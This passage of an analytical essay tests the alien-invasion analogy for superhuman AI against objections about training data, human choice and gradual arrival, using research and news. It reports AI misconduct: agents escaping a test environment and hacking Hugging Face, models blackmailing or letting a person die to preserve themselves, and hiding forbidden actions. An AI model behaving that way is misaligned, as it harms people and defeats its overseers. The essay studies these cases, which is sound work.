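An obvious way to learn the newcomers' aims is to watch how they behave. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how future AI would treat people, and about how much it matters that current systems mostly seem nice. In the alien case, good behavior would be weak evidence while the ships were far away. Aliens who cannot yet reach Earth have little chance to harm it, so thirty years of courteous messages would be compatible with almost any plan for their arrival.

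## The objection that AI is made from human data

Thirty years of courteous messages would reveal little about the aliens, partly because people would know nothing else about them. People know much more about AI. Companies train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, then train them further to be helpful, and customers abandon the models they dislike. Engineers can run a million tests on a model and look at the numbers inside it. The aliens would share no history, language or culture with anyone on Earth, and nobody could examine their brains before they landed.

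One reason to prepare for the aliens is that nobody knows what they want. If learning from human writing gives AI roughly human aims, or at least aims that people can discover, that reason is much weaker for AI. AI would still be more capable than people, and a bad outcome might still be permanent, but people would have far less to prepare for if they knew that AI meant well.

Barnett describes the most attractive version of such a future. AIs "born directly into our society" would share most human concepts because they learned from human data. They would work alongside people and befriend hundreds of millions of them, and people would evaluate, inspect and select them. He sees this as a simple extension of what companies already do, and expects customers to demand AI they can trust. He doesn't claim that all would go well, but his account includes two good reasons to expect AI to suit people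 better than aliens would: AI learns from people, and people choose which systems to keep.

### Likenesses and differences

*Analysis of key AI analogies* (Kohler, 2024), an essay on seven common comparisons, lists five ways AI resembles aliens and five ways it differs from them.

| Likenesses | Differences |
|---|---|
| Both could be far more powerful than people | AI comes from Earth, and people have some control over it |
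| Both are probably digital, since digital beings travel through space more easily | AI and human society depend on each other, while aliens would need nothing from us |
| Both would reshape their surroundings to suit digital life, with power grids and data centers | AI talks to people through millions of devices, while first contact would go through a few officials |
| Nobody knows whether either would be conscious | AI knows human languages and culture |
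| Both could have minds very unlike human ones | People can read and edit the numbers that make up an AI's "brain" |

Some of the similarities are guesses about aliens, such as the idea that they would be digital. Whether the newcomers are conscious matters for how people should treat them, but much less for whether to prepare. The last similarity is the most relevant to the objection, and Kohler's evidence for it comes from AI. Systems that learn by trial and error can find strategies no human would use, and they can fail in ways no human would, for instance when given an input designed to confuse them.

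AI differs from aliens in that it knows human culture and people can examine its internals. Both differences bear on its aims. Kohler adds that access to the internals would help with alignment only if people could interpret what they found, which so far they can do only in part. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to fully understand the mechanisms inside models. It has now turned mostly to work that could improve safety within about 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026).

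One reason for the change is that researchers have relied on reading models' written reasoning, and they worry that models increasingly reason without writing it down. The team found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. People have a complete record of an AI's inner workings, which they would never have with aliens, but they can't yet interpret most of it.

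### Imitating people and wanting what they want

The usual reply to the objection is that fluency in human language shows that a system can imitate people but doesn't show what goals it will pursue. A model trained on thousands of sermons and sales pitches can write either, but being able to write a sermon doesn't make it religious. Training a model to be helpful changes what it says and does in training, but people still have to infer why it behaves that way.

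OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, takes this view of his own company's systems. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) warns that the world is not ready for machines to keep getting smarter this quickly. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that AI is "grown more than designed" and that "we cannot assume it adheres to human principles by default".

He describes two ways to teach a model good conduct, according to 华尔街见闻's *RSI真的来了*, a Chinese summary of the essay. Developers can reward the model for behaving well, but the lesson may fail in situations that training did not cover. They can instead rely on the goodness it picks up from human writing, but that tends to weaken when they push the model very hard to solve difficult problems.

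The summary illustrates the first weakness with a case in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answer to a test question. The agents followed a rule against tricking people into giving them access, but broke nearly every other rule in their way. A person who had really absorbed the idea that it is wrong to trick people into giving access would almost certainly see that breaking in is wrong too. The agents had learned the rule without drawing the conclusion a human would draw from it, and the word "alien" is meant to suggest this sort of gap.

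There is also a serious case that models are human-like underneath. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns from text to simulate many characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. They accept that language models differ greatly from brains and that training one is quite unlike evolution or human learning, but they still find assistants like Claude "shockingly human-like", even in how they generalize from their training.

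Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a short account of the same idea, mentions that Claude once told employees it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Developers had no reason to teach it to say that, so the claim probably came from human text. But the example also supports the skeptics, because Claude has no body and was imitating someone who does.

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the character explains everything a model does. At one extreme is the view that the model has purposes of its own and plays the assistant only because that serves them. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* calls this the "masked shoggoth" view, after a popular cartoon of an alien creature in a friendly mask. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* raises a different worry, which applies even if the model has no purposes beyond the character's. It argues that a human-like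 character would not become superhuman in the way a human would, so it would probably end up with different values. That may be true, but how much it matters depends on how different the values would be, and nobody knows what a vastly more capable human would come to value either.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky and Soares

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the best-known case that training produces alien aims. They hold that nobody could realistically predict what a mature AI will prefer, and that its preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match human ones, whatever training its makers use.

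They support this mainly by comparing training with evolution. Natural selection favored traits that led our ancestors to leave more descendants. When sugar and fat were scarce, a taste for them had that effect, so people evolved to like sweet, fatty food rather than to want descendants. Once they had freezers, that taste led them to ice cream, which an observer who knew only what evolution was selecting for could hardly have predicted. Similarly, a model may behave well throughout its training because its preferences happen to produce good behavior there, but those preferences may produce quite different behavior once it has more power and more options.

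The most thorough published reply is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) by Barnett, who objects to analogies in general, and Erdil and Besiroglu, his co-founders at the AI company Mechanize. They complain that the book offers parables instead of evidence. Its chapter on why alignment fails includes a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI called Mink, but by their account almost no research on real models.

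They also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can act only on the genome, which holds much less information than a brain and doesn't record what an animal learns in its lifetime. Training directly adjusts every number in the network. They think training is more like how a person learns. For example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will predictably condemn it too.

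They are right about the genome, and this makes evolution a poor guide to how far a model's aims will stray. But their own comparison with a child's upbringing also has a weakness, because a child starts with inherited human feelings, such as a wish for approval, and a model has none unless training produces them. Medieval Europeans also taught that lending at interest was a sin, and merchants devised contracts to get round the ban. The teaching shaped what people said about interest more reliably than what they did when there was money to be made.

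The book's online appendix lists evidence from real systems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in a test, several models in an invented scenario chose to let a person die to preserve themselves, and the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares see these cases as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that the behaviors are "distinctly human, not alien", noting that Hitler was human. They add that such behavior is rare in AI, as it is in people.

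This answer settles the dispute over the word "alien" but somewhat weakens the reassurance. People blackmail each other, and a superhuman system with the motives of a human blackmailer would be a good reason to prepare. One reader similarly commented on the essay that if a single human became superintelligent, the risk of disaster would also be high, because that person would want things other people don't. The rarity of such motives is also less comforting in AI than in people, because a company may run millions of copies of one model, all with the same flaws.

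Barnett and colleagues' best point is that nobody should believe in a plot without some specific sign of one. They are replying to Yudkowsky and Soares, who say that friendly behavior tells us little about a model's motives because its makers trained it until it behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same of a coworker who brings in cookies, who might be generous or might be planning to poison the office.

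The reply would be decisive if AI were as familiar as coworkers. People trust the cookies because they have long experience with colleagues, very few of whom are poisoners, and nobody has such experience with superhuman AI. But a theory can't be refuted if it counts every bad act as support and no good act as evidence against it, and Barnett and colleagues are right to object to that. A fairer test is to train a model to behave well in one kind of situation and see what it does in another. Good behavior should carry over if models mostly learn what their makers meant, and should often break down if they learn something that only coincides with it in training.

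### What carries over from training

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments of this kind at Anthropic. The researchers tested an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, with three fictional dilemmas in which it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. On average it did so 22% of the time. They then gave copies of the model different extra training and tested each one again. The amounts below are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

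| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, but with the AI reasoning about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

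The examples in the second row all showed the right behavior in situations very like the test, but training on them helped only a little. In the last row's conversations, the user had the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, so the model saw no examples of an AI resisting temptation itself. Surprisingly, it did as well as the model trained on 28 times as much text close to the test. It also did best overall on a separate, broader audit of misbehavior, whereas training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior in audits of that kind.

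The quality of the advice made a large difference. Before training, the researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and why. When they skipped this step, the rate went back up to 19%.

These results count against Yudkowsky and Soares's strongest claim, that the link between training and motives is practically impossible to predict. The researchers did not predict everything, but they found a training method that also worked in situations unlike those in the training. The explanation they favor for the original misbehavior also complicates the objection from human data. They think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved like the AIs in the fiction it was trained on. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. When they trained a model on documents about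 the constitution and stories of admirable AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

So human data appears to have supplied both the bad behavior and the means of reducing it. Much of what people have written about AI is about machines that turn on their makers, which is a reason to take less comfort in AI's human origins.

Kutasov and colleagues state that aligning superintelligent AI remains unsolved and that they cannot rule out dangerous behavior their tests miss. The experiments mostly used small and medium-sized models and showed only what the models did. Models with different motives might pass the same tests.

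Seven months later, Lindsey, a co-author of the paper on personas, gave a gloomier account of the same company's models. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He was giving a general judgment, not a measurement, but he drew on newer models and on failures outside the laboratory. Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every model released since Claude Opus 4.5. Lindsey nevertheless reports that Claude and other systems have aimed cyberattacks at real people and computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

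The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious kind of training generalized poorly, and they needed many attempts to find something better. The phrase "made from human data" is also becoming less accurate, because companies now train models partly on text that other models wrote. Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind, in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found that deleting the examples that showed an unwanted trait often failed to remove it. A tendency to blackmail passed from the model that wrote the examples to the model trained on them, and Engels and Nanda could not identify which examples carried it. People who read the text may therefore not notice what a model inherits from other models.

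Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, all ten faults already had public tests, so the agents did not have to work out what to look for.

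Together, the experiments suggest that people can influence an AI's conduct far more than they could an alien's, but can't yet rely on that influence in new kinds of situations. The most important situation for superhuman AI is one in which the system could successfully defy people, and nobody can safely test that. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), thinks most current models are pretty well aligned and might even trust the values of one of them over an average person's, but he remains very worried about later models.

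### If the aliens had watched our television

Suppose the civilization on Sirius has learned everything it knows from our broadcasts. Its email arrives in perfect English and includes a joke about *The Simpsons*. People would be less frightened, and some preparation would be unnecessary, such as working out how to communicate with the aliens or explaining that humans need oxygen.

Governments would still not know why the aliens were coming. Aliens who watched people closely might wish them well, or might want something from them. A con artist, for example, studies a victim more carefully than most friends do. Governments would still need to prepare in ways that would help whatever the aliens' aims were.

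The earlier worked example shows roughly how much less preparation would be justified. Suppose people had put the chance of disaster at 20%, and the familiar email persuades them to halve it. The cheaper program, which cost about a week of world output and removed a tenth of the risk, would still be worthwhile, because it breaks even at 0.2%, a hundredth of the original estimate. The long pause, which breaks even at 10%, would go from clearly worthwhile to borderline. A shared language could also make preparation more effective, because people could question the visitors and bargain with them. If it halved the danger but doubled the share of the danger that preparation removes, preparing would be worth as much as before.

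A defender of the objection could fairly reply that these aliens had aims of their own before they picked up the first broadcast, whereas a language model has none before training. Suppose instead that the aliens hatch aboard the ship and grow up with nothing but our broadcasts. Their aims might then come partly from us, which is a real reason for hope. But the aims they formed would depend on how their brains learn from television and on what they watched. Some of it would be films about alien invasions, and they might conclude that visitors are supposed to invade, much as Claude seems to have picked up blackmail from stories about AI.

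Familiarity with humans would also make the aliens better at persuading us. If they had followed decades of our election campaigns and advertising, they would know which promises people believe and which fears move them. They would use this knowledge to avoid misunderstandings if they were kind, and otherwise to get what they wanted from us.

AI already has some skill at persuasion. In a study that Jack Clark describes in the newsletter Import AI, 1,242 Americans took a quiz while either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, tried to influence their answers. The model did this better than people did, whether it was steering them towards right answers or wrong ones, so an unusually convincing argument was not necessarily an honest one. The experiment concerned quiz answers, and people may be harder to move on matters they care about.

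People preparing for such visitors should therefore spend less on translators and more on safeguards that don't depend on anyone's impression of a conversation, such as requiring independent evidence for every claim and several signatures on every concession. This would be easier with the aliens, because a government could choose a few negotiators and train them to resist persuasion, whereas millions of people without such training already talk to AI every day.

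## The objection that people choose whether to build AI

Even aliens who grew up watching our television would come whether or not anyone wanted them, whereas superhuman AI will exist only if people build it. Russell conceded this in his Dulwich talk, saying that AI, "unlike aliens, is something over which we have some say". In Hinton's version of the analogy, people construct the aliens. Others see the difference as a reason to reject the comparison. A blog post, *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion* (2025), calls the analogy flawed because "humans will have opportunities to shape and influence AI" that they would not have with an alien civilization.

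Unlike an alien arrival, building AI is something people can choose not to do, but that is a poor reason not to prepare. Preparation includes research into safer designs and decisions to delay or stop, so anyone who says that people can just build AI well, or not build it, is recommending preparation. Having a choice would make preparation unnecessary only if people were sure to choose well without effort.

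Preparation is also more likely to work because people choose whether to build AI. If aliens were a million years ahead of humanity, preparing might reduce the risk so little that even a cheap program would be hard to justify. People can change what kind of AI they build, so the same effort could achieve much more.

### Design, delay and refusal

In an article for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain what people want, and expects this to make them more "controllable, and deferential". A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist being switched off, but one that may have misunderstood its objective has a reason to allow it, since it can take someone reaching for the switch as a sign that it is about to do harm. The proposal may fail in practice, because the machine still has to work out what people want from their behavior,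 which is often inconsistent. But people can at least try it, as they can try Hinton's proposal that developers build in a maternal instinct.

Delay would also help more with AI than with aliens. If the aliens arrived ten years late, people would have ten more years to prepare but still no aliens to study. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks extra time would have been nearly as useless for AI until recently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he compares slowing down in 2023 to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria", because the models of the time could not deceive or hack to any significant degree. Current models can, so researchers can study those faults directly. He believes another year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

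People could also refuse to build superhuman AI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts made an early case for considering this in *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (2022). Someone who fears that a machine will seize the world and destroy humanity might try to build a better-behaved machine that seizes it first. Grace thought that trying to prevent such machines altogether was at least as obvious a response while nobody knew how dangerous they were. In hindsight, Hinton has raised the possibility that AI should not have been built, and TechRadar used his remark as a headline: *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing it’*.

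### An event that people cause

People cannot change the arrival dates in the email from Sirius, but a forecast of superhuman AI is partly a forecast of what companies and governments will decide. Someone who reads that superhuman AI is due in 2030 and asks what to do before then has skipped the question of whether it has to arrive that year.

Even people who build AI sometimes write as though it were arriving from elsewhere. Amodei, whose company is among those building it, opened *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer would like to ask aliens how they survived their own technological adolescence. He called the period ahead "both turbulent and inevitable" and wrote that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power".

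Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." Karpf thinks new technologies develop where the money is, and that regulation can change where that is. By November Amodei sounded less fatalistic too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern AI.

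He seems to think that AI is bound to come and only its safety is undecided, which would make his two essays compatible. In January he also called the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The belief that AI is bound to come can also be self-fulfilling. A company that expects its rivals to build superhuman AI regardless has little reason to hold back, and once it presses on, its rivals have less reason to hold back.

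### What nobody gains from a fleet

Unlike an alien invasion fleet, AI can make money for companies and give governments a reason to race their rivals, and stopping it could mean giving up a cure for cancer. People who reason from the fleet to AI can easily forget these incentives, which are much of what makes AI hard to slow down.

In September Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and, as Karpf notes, claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. Kennedy reports that the company has committed $1 trillion to infrastructure, and that investors bought the shares despite Amodei's warnings that AI might wipe out humanity. The investor Paul Kedrosky compared the mood to "the last plane out of Saigon". Buyers were nervous about AI and saw the shares as a last chance to make money before something worse happened.

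Patients as well as shareholders stand to gain from AI. Amodei's father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, so he has a personal reason to consider the harm delay can do. Hinton thinks AI development will not stop, because AI is too valuable to science, medicine and education and the financial interests behind it are too strong, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of a podcast interview he gave in October.

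Astronomers tracking an alien fleet would have no stake in its arrival, whereas many of the people who best understand AI's dangers have made their living by advancing the technology. TIME wrote that Russell, for example, spent the first half of his career "hastening the arrival of the metaphorical aliens".

### The race as a game

AI developers often argue that if they stopped, someone more reckless would build advanced AI first. As Grace explained in TIME in 2023, this treats AI like a classic arms race. Many people describe such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do.

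An example with invented numbers shows when that description fits. Suppose that two developers, A and B, can each race or hold back. Leading alone is worth 10 to a developer, and trailing is worth 2. If both hold back, they develop the technology safely and share it, which is worth 6 to each. If both race, each has an even chance of leading or trailing, which is also worth 6 on average. Suppose also that any race, even one that only one developer runs, may end in a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

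| Chance of disaster in a race | Both hold back | Only A races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 each | A gets 8, B gets 1.6 | 4.8 each |
| 50% | 6 each | A gets 5, B gets 1 | 3 each |

At 20%, the top of Hinton's range, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 4.8 by racing and 1.6 by holding back. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so they both race and get 4.8 each instead of the 6 they would each get if both held back.

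If the chance of disaster is 50%, A does better to hold back as long as B does, because a safe 6 is better than an even chance of 10. If B races, A still does better to race. At this level of risk, restraint can last without any punishment for racing, provided each developer is confident that the other will hold back. A's best response to B's restraint changes at a 40% chance of disaster, where racing alone is also worth exactly 6.

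*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* accepts that description for nuclear arms races but rejects it for AI, and credits Grace with making the point earlier. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace writes that "going fast is not clearly good, even selfishly". A country that builds missiles first can usually expect to control them, whereas AI that escapes control endangers whoever built it. If a second racer adds to the danger, holding back can be the best response to a rival who races. In one example, a single racer creates a 50% chance of disaster, and holding back is the best response only if two racers would raise that chance above 83%.

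However, developers act on the risk they believe in, so a company that puts the risk at 5% will race even if the true figure is 50%. Better evidence of danger could therefore persuade developers not to race, whereas no evidence about the aliens could stop them from coming. If developers still expect to gain from racing, they need penalties to hold them back. Otherwise, they may need only a way to check on one another. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company, with roughly an employee's access, partly so that others can verify any promise to slow down.

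### Who answers for the harm

If the fleet attacks, the aliens are to blame, and people are at most to blame for not being ready, whereas an AI that does harm was made by people. In the alien story, preparing is a duty of humanity in general, but with AI the duty falls most heavily on the builders, because they impose a risk on other people who never accepted it.

In November Amodei argued that AI companies should be responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying AI regulations should not shield them. Britain's House of Lords applied much the same standard to the maker of the ginger beer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage approvingly in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), and agrees with Amodei that liability alone is not enough. A court can make a company pay only after the damage is done, and only as much as the company has, so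 the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent against a disaster that few people would survive.

According to Huxiu, Hinton wants makers of the most advanced AI to submit evidence that their systems are safe for independent review before release, as drug companies do with the US Food and Drug Administration. Nobody could require this of an alien fleet. At present, AI companies mostly release a model and deal with the problems afterwards.

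### How much choice people had in 2026

In 2026 some of the people building AI tried to slow it down. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported the first signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* on July 28. *Pacing the Frontier* said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Its signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who have more power than almost anyone to slow the research. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

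On September 12 Amodei published his first call for a slowdown, and within nine hours the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026). One answer is that a company that slows down alone may lose its lead without making anyone much safer. Another is that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are, as Amodei writes, "legally challenging" without government support. But the question was fair, because neither reason stops a company from delaying its own work a little.

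In November, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its safeguards, as Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) reports. It also promised, as an experiment, not to use any new frontier model for research on improving later ones until 14 days after training it. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project modeled the effects of these measures. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. Most progress continues during the delay because Anthropic's other research doesn't stop. The waiting periods would have a larger effect if companies kept to them throughout the period of rapid progress. The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by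 only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The waits gain so little time because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their figures are not independent confirmation. Lifland stresses that the estimates for the waiting periods are very uncertain and thinks 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. The training delay may also help more than the estimate indicates, because Anthropic meant it to produce better safeguards rather than a later arrival. Still, even the longer wait would gain far less than the extra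 year or two Amodei hoped for.

Some critics want AI development to stop completely. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström writes that 85 would have been more accurate. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China, because making the risk very small would take many years and America's lead is much shorter. If China refused, Lifland would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

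Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also argues that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. But he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example encourages others to race too.

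In 2023 Hinton saw no chance of a pause because he expected China not to stop. In November 2026 he told Kennedy that he was not convinced this justified carrying on. He asked whether one should join a company like Anthropic in the hope that it gets there first, "Or would you just try and slow everything down anyway?" The two positions can both be right, since China may well refuse to stop and winning is still worth much less if the winner cannot control what it builds.

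Sacks had a different complaint, that the November plan was "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out small ones. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report his reasoning that big AI companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses making small custom models cannot. The charge is weaker against Amodei's proposals than it would be against a law that covered those businesses, because his proposals are aimed at the most advanced models and the waiting period would burden the leading companies most. There is still good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules, since it may profit from rules it helped to write.

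VandeHei and Allen also found that, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. The companies had agreed in a day that AI should slow down, but the only delay among these measures that had begun amounted to a few days.

### If firms on Earth had ordered the fleet

Suppose the fleet is coming because five firms on Earth ordered it. The aliens have medicines and machines to sell, and each firm hopes they will land at its own port. The ships will turn back only if all five firms sign a recall.

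Most people would then want to know why the firms had not signed, and would expect governments to make them, rather than talk mainly about bunkers and translators. Yet the recall could easily fail. If each of five firms has an 80% chance of signing, independently of the others, all five sign only 33% of the time. With ten firms, the figure is 11%. Each firm would also have a reason to hold out until last, when it could demand the most for its signature. A director might publish sincere essays about the danger and still pay for the ships' fuel, because withdrawing one order would leave the fleet on course and give the business to a competitor.

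People would still need to prepare for a landing, but working on the recall might be a better investment. Based on the figures in the earlier example, a campaign that cost a week of world output and raised the chance of a recall by one percentage point would break even if a landing had a 2% chance of ending in disaster. If the recall also meant giving up benefits worth a year of world output, the break-even chance would be 3%.

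The AI case is easier in one respect, because even a partial halt would have some effect. If the leading companies stopped, superhuman AI would be delayed by roughly the time it took the others to catch up. The AI case is harder in another respect, because a halt might not last. Once the alien fleet has turned back, the danger is over, but anyone with enough chips and skill could start building superhuman AI again the following year. People who decided against building it would have to keep to that decision, and would need some way of finding out whether anyone else had begun.

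## The objection that AI arrives gradually

AI has been arriving gradually, whereas nobody in the alien story can study the visitors until the day they land. Companies release a somewhat better model every few months, the public uses it, and people find many of its faults while it is still too weak to do great harm. According to this objection, society can learn from weak systems how to handle strong ones, and the email from Sirius is a misleading analogy because the aliens arrive all at once, which gives people no chance to practice.

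On the gradual view, AI reaches and passes human ability in many steps, each leaving time to observe and correct. The length of the steps matters more than their number. If ten steps take a year each, people have ten years to adjust. If the first takes a year and each later step takes half as long as the one before, all ten take just under two years, and the last takes about 17 hours.

If the steps leave enough time, the objection weakens two of the reasons for preparing early. People could catch mistakes while they were small enough to reverse, and spread the work over decades instead of finishing it before a deadline. But AI would still end up more capable than people, and its aims might still be uncertain.

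### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor made an influential case for gradual arrival in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reject treating AI as "akin to a separate species", which is more or less what the alien analogy does. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is minor.

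Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the methods that make AI more capable from the products people build with them, and both from the slow process by which organizations learn to use those products well. Electric power took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to make factories much more productive. Owners had to redesign their factories around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers. They expect AI to take decades as well, even if the methods improve very fast.

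They expect change to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A program for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, then missed two thirds of the cases in real hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The game program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades of trial and improvement because engineers could not put them on busier roads until they were safe on quiet ones.

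Narayanan and Kapoor think the same process would weed out machines with badly mistaken goals. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it make important decisions. They accept that a system might behave well until it had enough power to misbehave. They call this an engineering problem, and point out that engineers can examine a system's internals, use other AI to detect deception, and rely on protections outside the model, such as financial controls.

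They do favor preparation in the form of resilience, by which they mean improving society's ability to cope with shocks. Their list includes early warning systems, whistleblower protection, compulsory accident reporting, and more technical expertise in government, all of which they expect to help however AI turns out. But they think that preparing for something like an alien fleet could do harm. They say that defending against a superhuman machine would require humanity "to unite against a common enemy, so to speak", with tight central control of the technology. Reagan hoped that a common enemy would make nations forget their differences. But if AI is a normal technology, central control would concentrate power, which they consider one of the main dangers, and would restrict the wide access to AI that they consider part of the defense.

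This is a good reason not to let the analogy determine the kind of preparation. It is a weaker reason to reject the analogy's conclusion, since the essay predicts that people on both sides will accept three of its four groups of policies. The essay also compares catastrophic misalignment with asteroid 2024 YR4, because in both cases the true risk might be zero and research could reveal whether it is. Yet astronomers responded to a 1.3% chance of impact with a formal warning and a worldwide observation campaign.

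### Crowding on Mars, and nuclear weapons in 1500

Andrew Ng, who worked on AI at Google and then at the Chinese search company Baidu, offered a different analogy from the alien arrival. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he says he doesn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he doesn't work on "overpopulation on the planet Mars". People may have colonized and overcrowded Mars in a few hundred years, but he thinks working on that problem today would be unproductive.

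Russell answered with the asteroid due in 2069. He also thinks a better Mars comparison than Ng's would be a plan to move the whole human race there without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat. Ng's comparison seems persuasive partly because nobody is about to move billions of people to Mars, but companies are already devoting enormous resources to more capable AI.

Overcrowding develops gradually, so colonists would notice a housing shortage years before it killed anyone and could build more housing. But they would need air within minutes of landing. Ng and Russell therefore disagree about what kind of problem AI is as well as when it will arrive, and neither story can show whether AI's worst failures would develop slowly, like overcrowding, or quickly, like suffocation.

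Ng's evidence for a long wait is out of date. He pointed out that translation programs had been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan says that AI translation had nearly matched people almost a decade earlier, which was probably only a few years after Ng spoke. Narayanan also says that the number of human translators has remained fairly stable, which gradualists can cite. In October 2023, Ng still considered talk of an existential threat vastly exaggerated, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction is overblown*.

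The economist Robin Hanson made a more careful case for waiting in *Russell's Human Compatible*, his 2020 review of Russell's book on the blog Overcoming Bias. Russell had suggested that superhuman AI might be eighty years away. Hanson objects that Russell wants the whole field to stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives, though he seemed to be asking only for a few people to study the problem. Hanson thinks nobody knows enough about such distant systems to justify so large a change. They might, for instance, be collections of small services, none of which acts on a global scale. Engineers have nearly always waited for a fairly concrete design before working out how to prevent it from failing.

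Hanson also rewrites the asteroid story so that people have learned only that some "thing" will "interact" with them at some future time, and that they will know much more about it a decade beforehand. He compares this to a warning about nuclear weapons in the year 1500. He thinks it is usually best in such cases to build up general resources and wait.

He is right that the asteroid makes the problem look better defined than it was. The aliens are much closer to his description, since nobody can tell from the email what they are or what they will do. The general resources he describes would also count as preparation, just as a bigger economy or better telescopes would in the alien case.

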